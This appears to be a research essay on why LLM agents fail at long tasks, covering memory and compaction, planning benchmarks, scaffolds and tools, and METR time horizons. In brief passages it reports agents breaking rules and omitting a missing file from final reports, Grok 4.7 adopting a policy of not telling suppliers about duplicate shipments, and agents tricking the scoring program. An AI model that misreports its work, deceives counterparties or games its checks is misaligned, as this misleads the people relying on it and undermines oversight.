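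A fresh session removes old mistakes and digressions that the model might otherwise imitate. The running-sum experiment gives some support for this, since models did better when the researchers removed all but the latest turns. But a fresh session also loses anything missing from the file, including the reasons for earlier decisions. A file that wrongly lists a task as finished is worse, because the new session contains no record of the earlier work that would reveal the error.

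The best controlled evidence concerns compaction. Shiyang Chen found that agents broke rules in 38% of cases when the scaffold kept only the most recent messages, and in 26% when a model wrote a summary. They broke none when the scaffold kept the beginning and end of the history and cut the middle, because the rule was at the beginning. Rules survived 88% of the time in summaries of up to 300 words, but only 23% of the time in summaries of 15 words. Violations rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

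The most effective remedy was to copy the rules word for word into the prompt after every compaction, which Shiyang Chen calls constraint pinning. It brought violations back to zero and took up only about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. They carried out 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the full history. But someone has to identify the rules first, so pinning can't protect a preference the user never stated outright or a fact whose importance becomes clear only later.

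The evidence for notes is more mixed. In the first Vending-Bench, the human player wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers and used them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read the summaries. GPT-4o mini used the memory tools about equally often whether its context window held 10,000 tokens or 60,000, so it didn't make up for a small window by taking more notes.

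Vending-Bench 2 added better tools for notes and reminders, and the best models tested on it stay on course for a year. But these models are much newer, so the improvement can't be credited to the tools alone. Grok 4.3 averaged $35 on the same benchmark, which suggests that the tools help only models that can use them well. Notes can also preserve a bad decision. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes, as a standing policy, that it would not tell suppliers when they had sent a shipment twice.

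None of these methods ensures an honest final report, because an agent can record the missing file in its notes and still not mention it in the report. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce such omissions in the GPT-6.2 models. Checking the work directly, for example by running tests or opening the files, is more reliable, but it requires a goal that someone can confirm has been met.

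## Could the agents make a workable plan?

An agent that remembered everything and never gave up would still fail if it chose the wrong steps. Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution means carrying them out. A plan is workable if each step is possible when the agent reaches it and completing them all achieves the goal. For example, a cook's plan to roast a chicken before buying one is unworkable, but burning the chicken after buying it is a failure of execution.

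### A to-do list that outgrew the work

AutoGPT's model wrote a new plan at every step, and the scaffold never checked the model's commands against the plan. So a plan could include an action the agent had no command for, such as uploading files to a server, and the run would continue.

BabyAGI did keep its plan from one step to the next, but it rewrote the plan after every task. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* incorrectly described it as planning a whole sequence at once and then acting on it. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* contains the code for one version and the log of a short run. The run's objective was "Write a weather report for SF today", the same goal that AutoGPT finished in three steps with an invented forecast.

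The run began with the task "Make a todo list". The model's output was a plan to check the temperature range, gather temperature data, write the report and publish it. The program then created and reordered its tasks, which left five waiting, with "Publish the weather report" last. In the second cycle the model output a temperature forecast of 55°F to 68°F. The program removed that task and added five more, including research into historical weather patterns and a comparison of the forecast with the historical average. Nine tasks were now waiting, and publishing was still last. In the third cycle the model gave a current temperature of 65°F and a range of 60°F to 70°F. The run then reached its three-cycle limit without producing a report.

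If every cycle had pushed publishing back four places, the agent would never have reached it. The prompts made this likely, because the reordering call included the instruction "Do not remove any tasks" and no call had the model check whether a task was possible or the objective had been met. This agent had no tools, so it could not look up the weather or publish anything, and LangChain describes BabyAGI as able to "pretend to execute tasks". The two temperature ranges probably differ because this version passed on the names of finished tasks but not their results.

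Three cycles is a very small sample. The code also doesn't specify GPT-4, so a weaker model may have written the lists, and a stronger one might have added fewer tasks. E2B, a company that makes software for running agents, describes a later version of Nakajima's design that creates the task list once and records which tasks depend on which, so that each task receives the relevant earlier results. This stops the list from growing, but the list also can't reflect what the agent discovers along the way.

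### Stacking blocks

Finding out whether the model itself could plan requires a more controlled test. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University had been working on one since 2022. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) used problems from automated planning, a long-established field in which a program can check every step of an answer.

The best known is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves coloured blocks on a table. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are true afterwards. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In one problem, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to get the orange block onto the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, moved the red block to the table, picked up the orange block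 and stacked it on the red one. The plan works, although moving the red block was unnecessary.

GPT-4 found a valid plan for only 34.3% of 600 such problems, all with three to five blocks. It did better at judging whether someone else's plan would work (58.6%) and at making a new plan after an unexpected change (48.1%).

The researchers also disguised the problems by replacing the names of the actions and relations with misleading words. This makes no difference to a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the disguised problems when the prompt included a worked example, and one of 600 when it didn't. Even with a key for translating the words back, it solved only 10%. Kambhampati's group took this as evidence that language models retrieve approximate matches from their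 training text rather than work out what each action would lead to.

The computer scientist Cal Newport went further in a 2024 essay, arguing that language models would never truly plan, however large they became, because their fixed design does not let them simulate the future. In one of his examples, GPT-4 had to change one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 to make the total 106. A person can see ahead that 7 × 6 would work, but GPT-4 got it wrong. A reader replied that the design is less fixed than this suggests, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, so it can work through a plan in writing and then follow it. Reasoning models use this loop heavily.

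### Planning a holiday

Blocksworld is very different from the goals people gave AutoGPT. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on a more familiar task, planning trips of three to seven days. For each of 1,225 requests, the agent had to search databases of flights, restaurants and accommodation and return a complete itinerary. The itinerary had to meet the traveller's stated requirements, such as a budget, and follow eight commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. Graduate students found at least one solution to every request, taking about 12 minutes each. The researchers then based each budget on the cost of the student's plan, which left little slack.

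GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, produced an acceptable itinerary for 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests. When the researchers chose the cities and gave it all the necessary information, its success rate was 4.4%. Poor searching therefore explains only a small part of its failures.

When given the information it needed, GPT-4 Turbo chose a sensible route between cities 99% of the time. It stayed within budget on only 25% to 37% of trips, depending on their difficulty, and met the accommodation's minimum number of nights on 29% to 37%. Unlike a route, which can be built one city at a time, a budget has to account for every choice in the plan.

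The scoring also makes the model's individual decisions look worse than they were, because a plan has to satisfy every rule to pass. GPT-4 Turbo satisfied 80.6% of the commonsense rules. If the eight rules were equally hard and independent, it would satisfy all of them on 0.806⁸, or about 18%, of trips, which is close to the measured 15.2%. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from errors compounding across the rules.

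### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones in September 2024. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it was still unreliable on harder versions, solving 23.6% of problems that needed at least 20 actions. When they gave it 100 impossible goals, it recognised 27 of them and wrote complete but useless plans for 54. It also cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

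Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much larger problems, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains and tested the models on two versions of each, one with its normal names and one with random strings in their place. The models could not use tools.

| | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
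|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, despite the random names, so earlier exposure may have helped it there. It never recognised the other four, but it still solved 134 of their disguised tasks, only seven fewer than with normal names. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only retrieve familiar plans. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 to its training in reasoning. The conventional planner still needs far less computing power.

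Planning ability also varies a good deal between recent models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of disguised Blocksworld problems unaided, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%, though the two may have done different amounts of reasoning before answering. When GPT-5.4 only translated each problem into a formal language, with help correcting its errors, and a conventional planner searched for the solution, the combination solved every problem. GPT-5.4 could therefore describe these problems accurately even though it could not reliably solve them itself.

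Progress on TravelPlanner was slower. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 passed 21.2% of the test requests. A much smaller open model, which the team trained on just 180 requests using reinforcement learning, passed 56.9%. The paper also cites a system that reached 93.9% by passing the constraints to an external solver.

But GPT-5's low score partly reflects commonsense rules that the prompt doesn't state. GPT-5 met every stated requirement on 71% of trips but every commonsense rule on only 23%. One of the small trained models, which passed 39.9% of requests overall, scored 46% on stated requirements and 69% on commonsense rules. Its advantage over GPT-5 came from learning what the test checks for, which is useful but not quite the same as planning better.

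*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to TravelPlanner, also found that agents usually failed to make a workable plan. It tested 15 agents on 533 solvable travel requests. The best, GPT-5.6, produced a fully workable plan for 46.2% of them, and the median agent for 6.6%. Some requests implied needs without stating them, for example by mentioning elderly travellers but not the hotel facilities they would need. GPT-5.6 met the unstated needs in only 46.3% of these requests, but passed each of the other checks at least 86.7% of the time.

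### When execution gets the blame, and when planning does

Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken bad execution for bad planning. In their running-sum experiment, models failed even though the prompt supplied the whole plan. They say the same of a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues, in which reasoning models broke down on longer versions of a task. Those models followed a correct plan for many steps before they went wrong, so the failure was evidently in execution.

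This works better for long tasks than for short ones. The 600 Blocksworld problems needed between 2 and 16 actions, and GPT-4 failed two thirds of them. Even PlanBench doesn't cleanly separate planning from tracking the blocks, because a model has to know where every block is after each action to write a valid plan. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sequence of actions and asked for the resulting arrangement, it was right only 31.8% of the time. Some of its bad plans may therefore have come from losing track of the blocks, and unfamiliar names would also have made the blocks harder to track.

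TravelPlanner's logs also contain many execution errors. Some agents searched for flights in the wrong year, found nothing, and repeated the search until the run ended. One used the same flight number for the outward and return journeys. Others wrote that they needed to keep costs down, then picked options apparently at random.

METR's reviewers attributed only a small share of failures to poor planning or a poor choice of tools. That supports Sinha and colleagues, but these labels can easily miss cases where an agent chooses the wrong goal or breaks a goal down badly. METR gave its agents tasks with clear instructions, so they seldom had to decide what was worth doing. Breaking a goal down badly often shows up later as a different kind of failure. A reviewer would probably have recorded that Dan Corin's investment agent gave up, although the first point of its plan was impossible. BabyAGI's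 weather run would be even harder to label, because the model answered every task and no command failed.

According to the labels, planning caused 13% of GPT-4's failures. If bad plans also caused every loop and early exit, the share would be 77%. That figure is surely too high, but the labels alone can't show by how much.

Bad decomposition can also go unnoticed in a handover between agents, as it did in METR's Harvard run. Newer models still do relatively badly at this kind of work. In *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that plan tasks on a phone, GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9% overall but 53.9% on collaboration with sub-agents. The lower score may just reflect harder tasks in that category.

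### The goals that exposed weak planning

Planning mattered most when an early choice limited later ones, and least in tasks like AgentBench's household chores, where the next step was obvious and the result came back at once. For example, an agent on a tight budget can book a reasonable flight and hotel but leave too little money for the rest of the trip. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models still struggled with limits on time and money that apply to a whole plan.

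Goals such as "increase net worth" were probably harder to plan for, because the agent had to invent the intermediate goals as well as order them. HustleGPT's first-day plan included advertising for a website that never got any products. The plan omitted getting something to sell, which had to happen before advertising could bring in money. The block puzzles don't measure how much better newer models are at planning for such goals, because each puzzle gives the exact goal and every possible action.

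## Were the tools and the surrounding software holding the models back?

A workable plan still fails if the agent has no command for one of the steps, or if a command returns useless output. Both happened often in 2023, and many users thought better software would fix most of the failures they saw. Researchers can test this fairly directly by keeping the model and changing the software around it, or the other way round.

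### What the tools could not do

In 2023, a developer asked AutoGPT for the top executives at a company. GPT-4 chose a sensible search query, which led to the company's "About" page, where the executives had profiles. But the browsing tool garbled the page's layout, and the agent returned the address of a LinkedIn profile and a link to marketing material. The developer also found the search function too limited, so they tried a different set-up. It used SerpApi, a commercial service that returns Google results as structured data, and Guidance, a Microsoft library that makes a model fill in a template instead of writing freely. The developer got much further with this set-up than with AutoGPT.

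That is one person's impression, with no count of successes, and two things had changed at once. Another developer suspected that even SerpApi's results needed cleaning up before a model could use them, but never got a version working. A third wanted rental properties within an hour of New York and wrote out the plan in advance: list the towns, look up the commuting times, then compare rents with sale prices. Nearly all the necessary tools existed, yet attempts at tasks like this with GPT-4 and its plugins quickly failed.

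Some limits came from missing capabilities rather than poor quality. In the spring of 2023, developers could send GPT-4 only text, so it could not see a page's layout or a computer's screen. AutoGPT had no command for clicking a button, signing in to an account, paying for something or asking the user a question. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* noted that an agent could invent a step and then get stuck because it received so little outside feedback.

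Removing such limits was not enough for agents to succeed. HustleGPT did not succeed even though it had a person to sign in and pay on its behalf. In TheAgentCompany's simulated office, agents could ask colleagues for missing information, but the best agent still finished fewer than a third of its tasks.

### Better tools for the same model

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest early experiment on tools in *SWE-agent*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo real bug reports from Python projects and counted a bug as fixed if the project's tests passed afterwards. In the simplest version, the agent worked through an ordinary command line, designed for people. The agent could rewrite a whole file to change three lines, and if the change broke something, the command line usually gave no sign.

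SWE-agent replaced this with a small set of commands designed for a language model. One opened a file and showed 100 lines at a time. Another replaced a range of lines and immediately displayed the result. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the scaffold discarded it and displayed the error to the model. Search commands returned a short list of matches, and if there were more than 50, the scaffold displayed a message to narrow the search. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and ran the agent on 300 tasks.

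| Interface given to GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history kept, not just the last five results | 15.0% |
| 30 lines of a file shown at a time | 14.3% |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| Ordinary command line only | 11.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

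A difference of three points is only nine tasks, which could easily be chance. The larger differences are probably real. In one of them, a search tool modelled on those in text editors did worse than no search tool. The agent tended to press "next" until it had looked at every match, where a person would have stopped after a few, and this used up its budget or its context window. So at least some of the looping in early agents may have come from tools that made looping easy.

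The syntax check dealt with failed edits, another common way for agents to get stuck. More than half of SWE-agent's runs on the full set of 2,294 tasks included at least one. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance dropped to 57.2%. Self-conditioning could explain the drop, but harder edits are also more likely to fail the first time.

Even with these tools, GPT-4 Turbo failed 82% of the tasks. When Yang and colleagues had another model sort the failures, about half were fixes that didn't solve the problem or were too narrow, and 23.4% were chains of failed edits. Better editing tools might have prevented some of the failed edits, but they could do little when the agent edited the file successfully and the code itself was wrong.

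Work on web browsing gave a similar result. *WebArena*'s agents read a page as a long structured text listing its elements. *AgentOccam* (2024) describes an agent with simpler commands and a page format closer to the text that models are trained on. The agent used no extra modules or model calls, but it beat two more elaborate agents on WebArena by 9.8 and 5.9 percentage points.

### What scaffolding added to GPT-4

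By the end of 2023, researchers had made a serious argument that scaffolds could do much more. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and similar additions, and expressed each gain as the amount of extra training compute needed to match it. Some gains were equivalent to using 10 to 100 times more training compute. But the review also included further training on particular skills, such as using a web browser, so it wasn't a test of scaffolds alone.

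METR (2024) tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the surrounding software by testing versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which could only run commands and Python code. The 195 tasks were moderately easy and included small programming jobs, server repairs and questions from GAIA. The raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded 5% of the time, while the June 2023 release succeeded 30% of the time.

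METR then kept that release and improved the scaffold. It added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, picked the best one. The success rate rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the effect of OpenAI's training may be overstated. It also tried a limited range of techniques on the scaffold and expected substantial room for improvement.

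METR ran an August 2023 release of AutoGPT and an agent built from LangChain's components on the same tasks. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. AutoGPT's elaborate prompt and long command list seem to have made GPT-4 worse at these tasks, which fits AutoGPT's poor result on GAIA. However, METR had to modify AutoGPT to run it, which may have hurt its performance.

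Later scaffolds have also grown without getting better results. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study of 35 consecutive releases of one coding scaffold. With the model held fixed, the study found no significant gain in score, while the number of tokens nearly doubled. More planning isn't always useful either. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that a scaffold that breaks a task into many parts can give a step instructions that don't match what it turns out to need.

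### The same scaffold with different models

Changing the model inside AutoGPT had a much larger effect. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) tested four models in AutoGPT on 134 simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. GPT-4 completed 48.5% of them, Anthropic's Claude 8.2%, GPT-3.5 7.5%, and Vicuna, a small open model, none. When the researchers added suggestions from a model trained on the task, GPT-4's score rose slightly, to 51.5%, but GPT-3.5's fell to 3.0%, apparently because the weaker model could not filter out bad suggestions.

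The scaffold mattered here too. GPT-4 scored 78% in AgentBench's version of the same household, where the prompt gave it more help. The two tests used different selections of tasks, so the gap of about 30 points is only a rough measure of the scaffold's effect, but it is much larger than the gain METR found.

More recent comparisons mostly find small differences between competent scaffolds. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), OpenCode (an open-source rival), and mini-SWE-agent (a stripped-down successor to SWE-agent). They also repeated runs without changing anything, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On 45 programming tasks that would take a person at least an hour, a typical repeat changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%.

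Scores did differ between scaffolds for some models. With one of Alibaba's Qwen models, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on a larger set of tasks. This was probably because some of the model's replies hit a length limit, after which Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode didn't. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 harder tasks. Costs also differed. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not solve detectably more tasks.

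These tasks are fairly short, and a good scaffold might matter more on longer ones. METR (2026) tested this by measuring time horizons for the same model in a plain scaffold and a commercial one. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple loop of acting and reading the result. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, the action-scoring scaffold that METR had originally developed for o1-preview. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

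Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work "if you want", though no user was there. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought small prompt changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might moderately improve the results. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

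### How tools have improved

Developers have fixed many of the faults of 2023. Other companies followed OpenAI in adding a built-in format for tool calls, so scaffolds rarely need to repair malformed replies. Agents now usually run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can test a program and read its errors without damaging the user's computer. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format that lets a service describe its tools once for any compatible agent. The company also released a model that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard.

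Agents can now get into private accounts more easily because users grant them access. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) mentions that users of Muse, Meta's AI assistant, often connect their email and calendars to it. An AutoGPT user would have had to write much of the code for that connection themselves.

Operating ordinary software remains difficult for agents, and the interface still makes a large difference. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes a system in which one agent attempts practice tasks on a computer while a second studies the attempts and writes new commands for the first to use. With these commands, a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 21.3% of the tasks in OSWorld V2, a test of using desktop programs. That was 3.8 times its score with a fixed interface and slightly higher than the 20.6% scored by Claude Opus 4.8, a much more expensive model.

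An agent also needs a way to check what its commands did. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers forbade an agent to inspect its work. One task was to turn a chair to face a table. When the agent could look, it read the chair's starting angle, set the right rotation and checked the saved scene. When it couldn't, it turned the chair 180 degrees and received a message that the command had succeeded, but the chair still faced the wrong way.

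*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that adapting agents to software made for people is only a stopgap, and that developers should redesign the software for machines to use. A redesign would help most with programs that offer only buttons and menus. Programmers' tools already work through text, which is probably one reason agents got good at programming first.

### Does long-task ability lie in the model or the scaffold?

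Researchers still disagree about this, partly because they measure it in different ways. Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits everyone at a dinner. For the 11 models they tested in every scaffold, the choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of scaffold 0.36%. But those models ranged from very weak to very strong, and among the five best, the choice of model explained 65.6% and the choice of scaffold 16.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, passed 53.2% of its attempts in Claude Code and about 63% to 65% in each of the other scaffolds.

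OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds, had the highest average by a hundredth of a point, and several of the researchers help to maintain it. The ranking also depended on details of the grading. In the dinner task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the files they had used. When Koc and colleagues rescored the whole test without criteria of this kind or criteria about outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first.

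*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also found that the model mattered more: the range across models was 5.2 times as wide as the range across scaffolds. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the public results of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did, after controlling for the benchmark and the price of each run. Controlling for price probably favours the scaffold, because stronger models tend to cost more, so price accounts for some of the difference between models. Their finding is useful to someone with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that scaffolds contribute more to what agents can do.

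The disagreement might not fade as models improve, because better models don't necessarily need less help. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds. Contrary to his expectation, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. Its scores on those questions differed by up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds when runs affected by a software defect were left out, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. Not all of the gap comes from structure, since the simple scaffold also had different web tools from the other two. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points on the same questions.

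*Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven scaffolds, and its results were equally mixed. Stronger models' performance varied less between scaffolds under a lenient standard of success (a correlation of −0.73), but this relationship almost disappeared when only full marks counted (+0.16).

People who use agents every day often think the scaffold matters more than these tests suggest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in practical work came from Claude Code and Codex, and criticises METR for testing models in its own scaffolds. METR's comparisons are evidence against this, at least for unattended runs. But a tool that makes it easy for a person to step in and correct the agent could be a real advance without raising scores on unattended tests. Chen and colleagues say that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent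 can finish, though they also list the question as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

The effects of the model and the scaffold are also getting harder to separate, because companies can train a model inside the scaffold it will be used with. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Most comparisons also test only competent scaffolds, on tasks of a few hours at most, so they provide little evidence about runs that last for days, where the scaffold has to manage notes, summaries and restarts. A badly connected scaffold can ruin a good model's results. In another study that Liu and Han describe, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one.

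AutoGPT was probably a scaffold of this damaging kind, since GPT-4 did better with a much simpler one. With better search, a cleaner way of reading pages and commands like SWE-agent's, AutoGPT would very likely have been useful for small jobs such as finding the names of a company's executives. It is much less likely that it could have finished the projects people gave it. If a project consisted of five tasks like those in METR's 2024 test, and each had to succeed on the first try, METR's improvements to the scaffold would have raised GPT-4's chance of finishing from about 0.2% ($0.30^5$) to 0.8% ($0.38^5$).

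Newer models need far less help from the surrounding software. The core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code, and the model's only tool is the command line. SWE-bench uses it to compare models on equal terms because it is so simple. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 65% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, compared with the 70% Anthropic reported using its own scaffold. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of their 45 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent, and 36 or 37 in Claude Code. When they removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo lost more than two fifths of its successes when Yang and colleagues removed its edit command.

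## How much longer are the tasks agents can finish now, and why?

In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 could finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes. By November 2026, the strongest public models did as well on tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. Both figures are time horizons from METR, whose chart of them is probably the most famous in AI. Time horizons measure task length by how long people need, though people often read the chart as showing how long agents can run.

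### From timed experts to a curve

METR begins with tasks that a program can score. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours.

To measure how long a task is, METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to finish it as fast as they can, using broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. Successes at one hour and four hours give a task length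 of two hours rather than two and a half.

The agent then tries each task in six separate runs, with limits on time and tokens. A program scores every run. Reviewers read the runs in which the agent seems to have tricked the program, and correct the scores where necessary.

METR then fits a curve to the results. If *p*(*t*) is the agent's chance of finishing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

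$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here *α* reflects the agent's ability, and *β* is how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so nine variations on one problem count as much as three unrelated tasks.

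Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and *β* is 0.6, which makes its 80% horizon about a fifth as long. It finishes 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it fails some tasks well below its horizon and finishes some well above it.

The curve is a convenient summary, but it doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's curve and an exponential decay, the shape Ord first proposed, to models' results on a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons, so a good fit can't show which account of failure is right.

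### What the hours mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent works. An AutoGPT loop could run all night on a model with a four-minute horizon, while a current agent may need only an hour or two for a task that takes a person eight hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. They often write in one attempt what a person would write, test and rewrite.

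METR's experts also see each task for the first time, as a new employee or a freelancer would. A colleague with years of experience with the same code would probably need less time.

A task counts as long only if its parts depend on each other. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem and the next step makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Early agents were worst at this kind of work.

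### From four minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | – |
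| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour |
| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | about a working week | – |

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected the figures for o3 and GPT-5 when METR published them, and the one for Opus 4.5 comes from episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because METR has changed its tasks twice. The change in January 2026 moved Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and GPT-4 from five minutes to four. METR re-estimated 14 models at the time, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

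The growth has also sped up. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. On METR's new task suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days.

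In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks much longer than those in the earlier suites. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time of the task horizon as roughly 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times if it doubles every seven months.

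Even people close to the measurements have found progress hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she withdrew this forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and guessed more than 100 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, the November figure is well above her first guess and below her second, although the tasks had changed.

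### Few long tasks, and guessed times

Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had first estimated 14 hours 30 minutes in February, then revised the figure on 3 March to correct a mistake in its curve fitting. In the February estimate, the 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. That gap is much wider than the one Kwa and colleagues had found for earlier models.

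The interval is wide because the test had few tasks that the model could not solve. METR expected 19 of the software engineering tasks to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least once, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. A slightly different choice of long tasks could have moved the estimate by many hours.

METR also had to estimate how long many of these tasks take. It had timed people successfully on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of more than eight hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29% of all 228 tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded. Timing several experts on a task that takes days is slow and expensive, and if most of them fail, METR still has no usable time.

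METR's main response to the shortage of long tasks was to add a warning to its chart in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and then to release longer tasks in November. The full title of the November update includes the phrase "getting harder to measure", referring to capabilities. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates, so METR has done more to increase the number of long tasks than to reduce its reliance on estimates.

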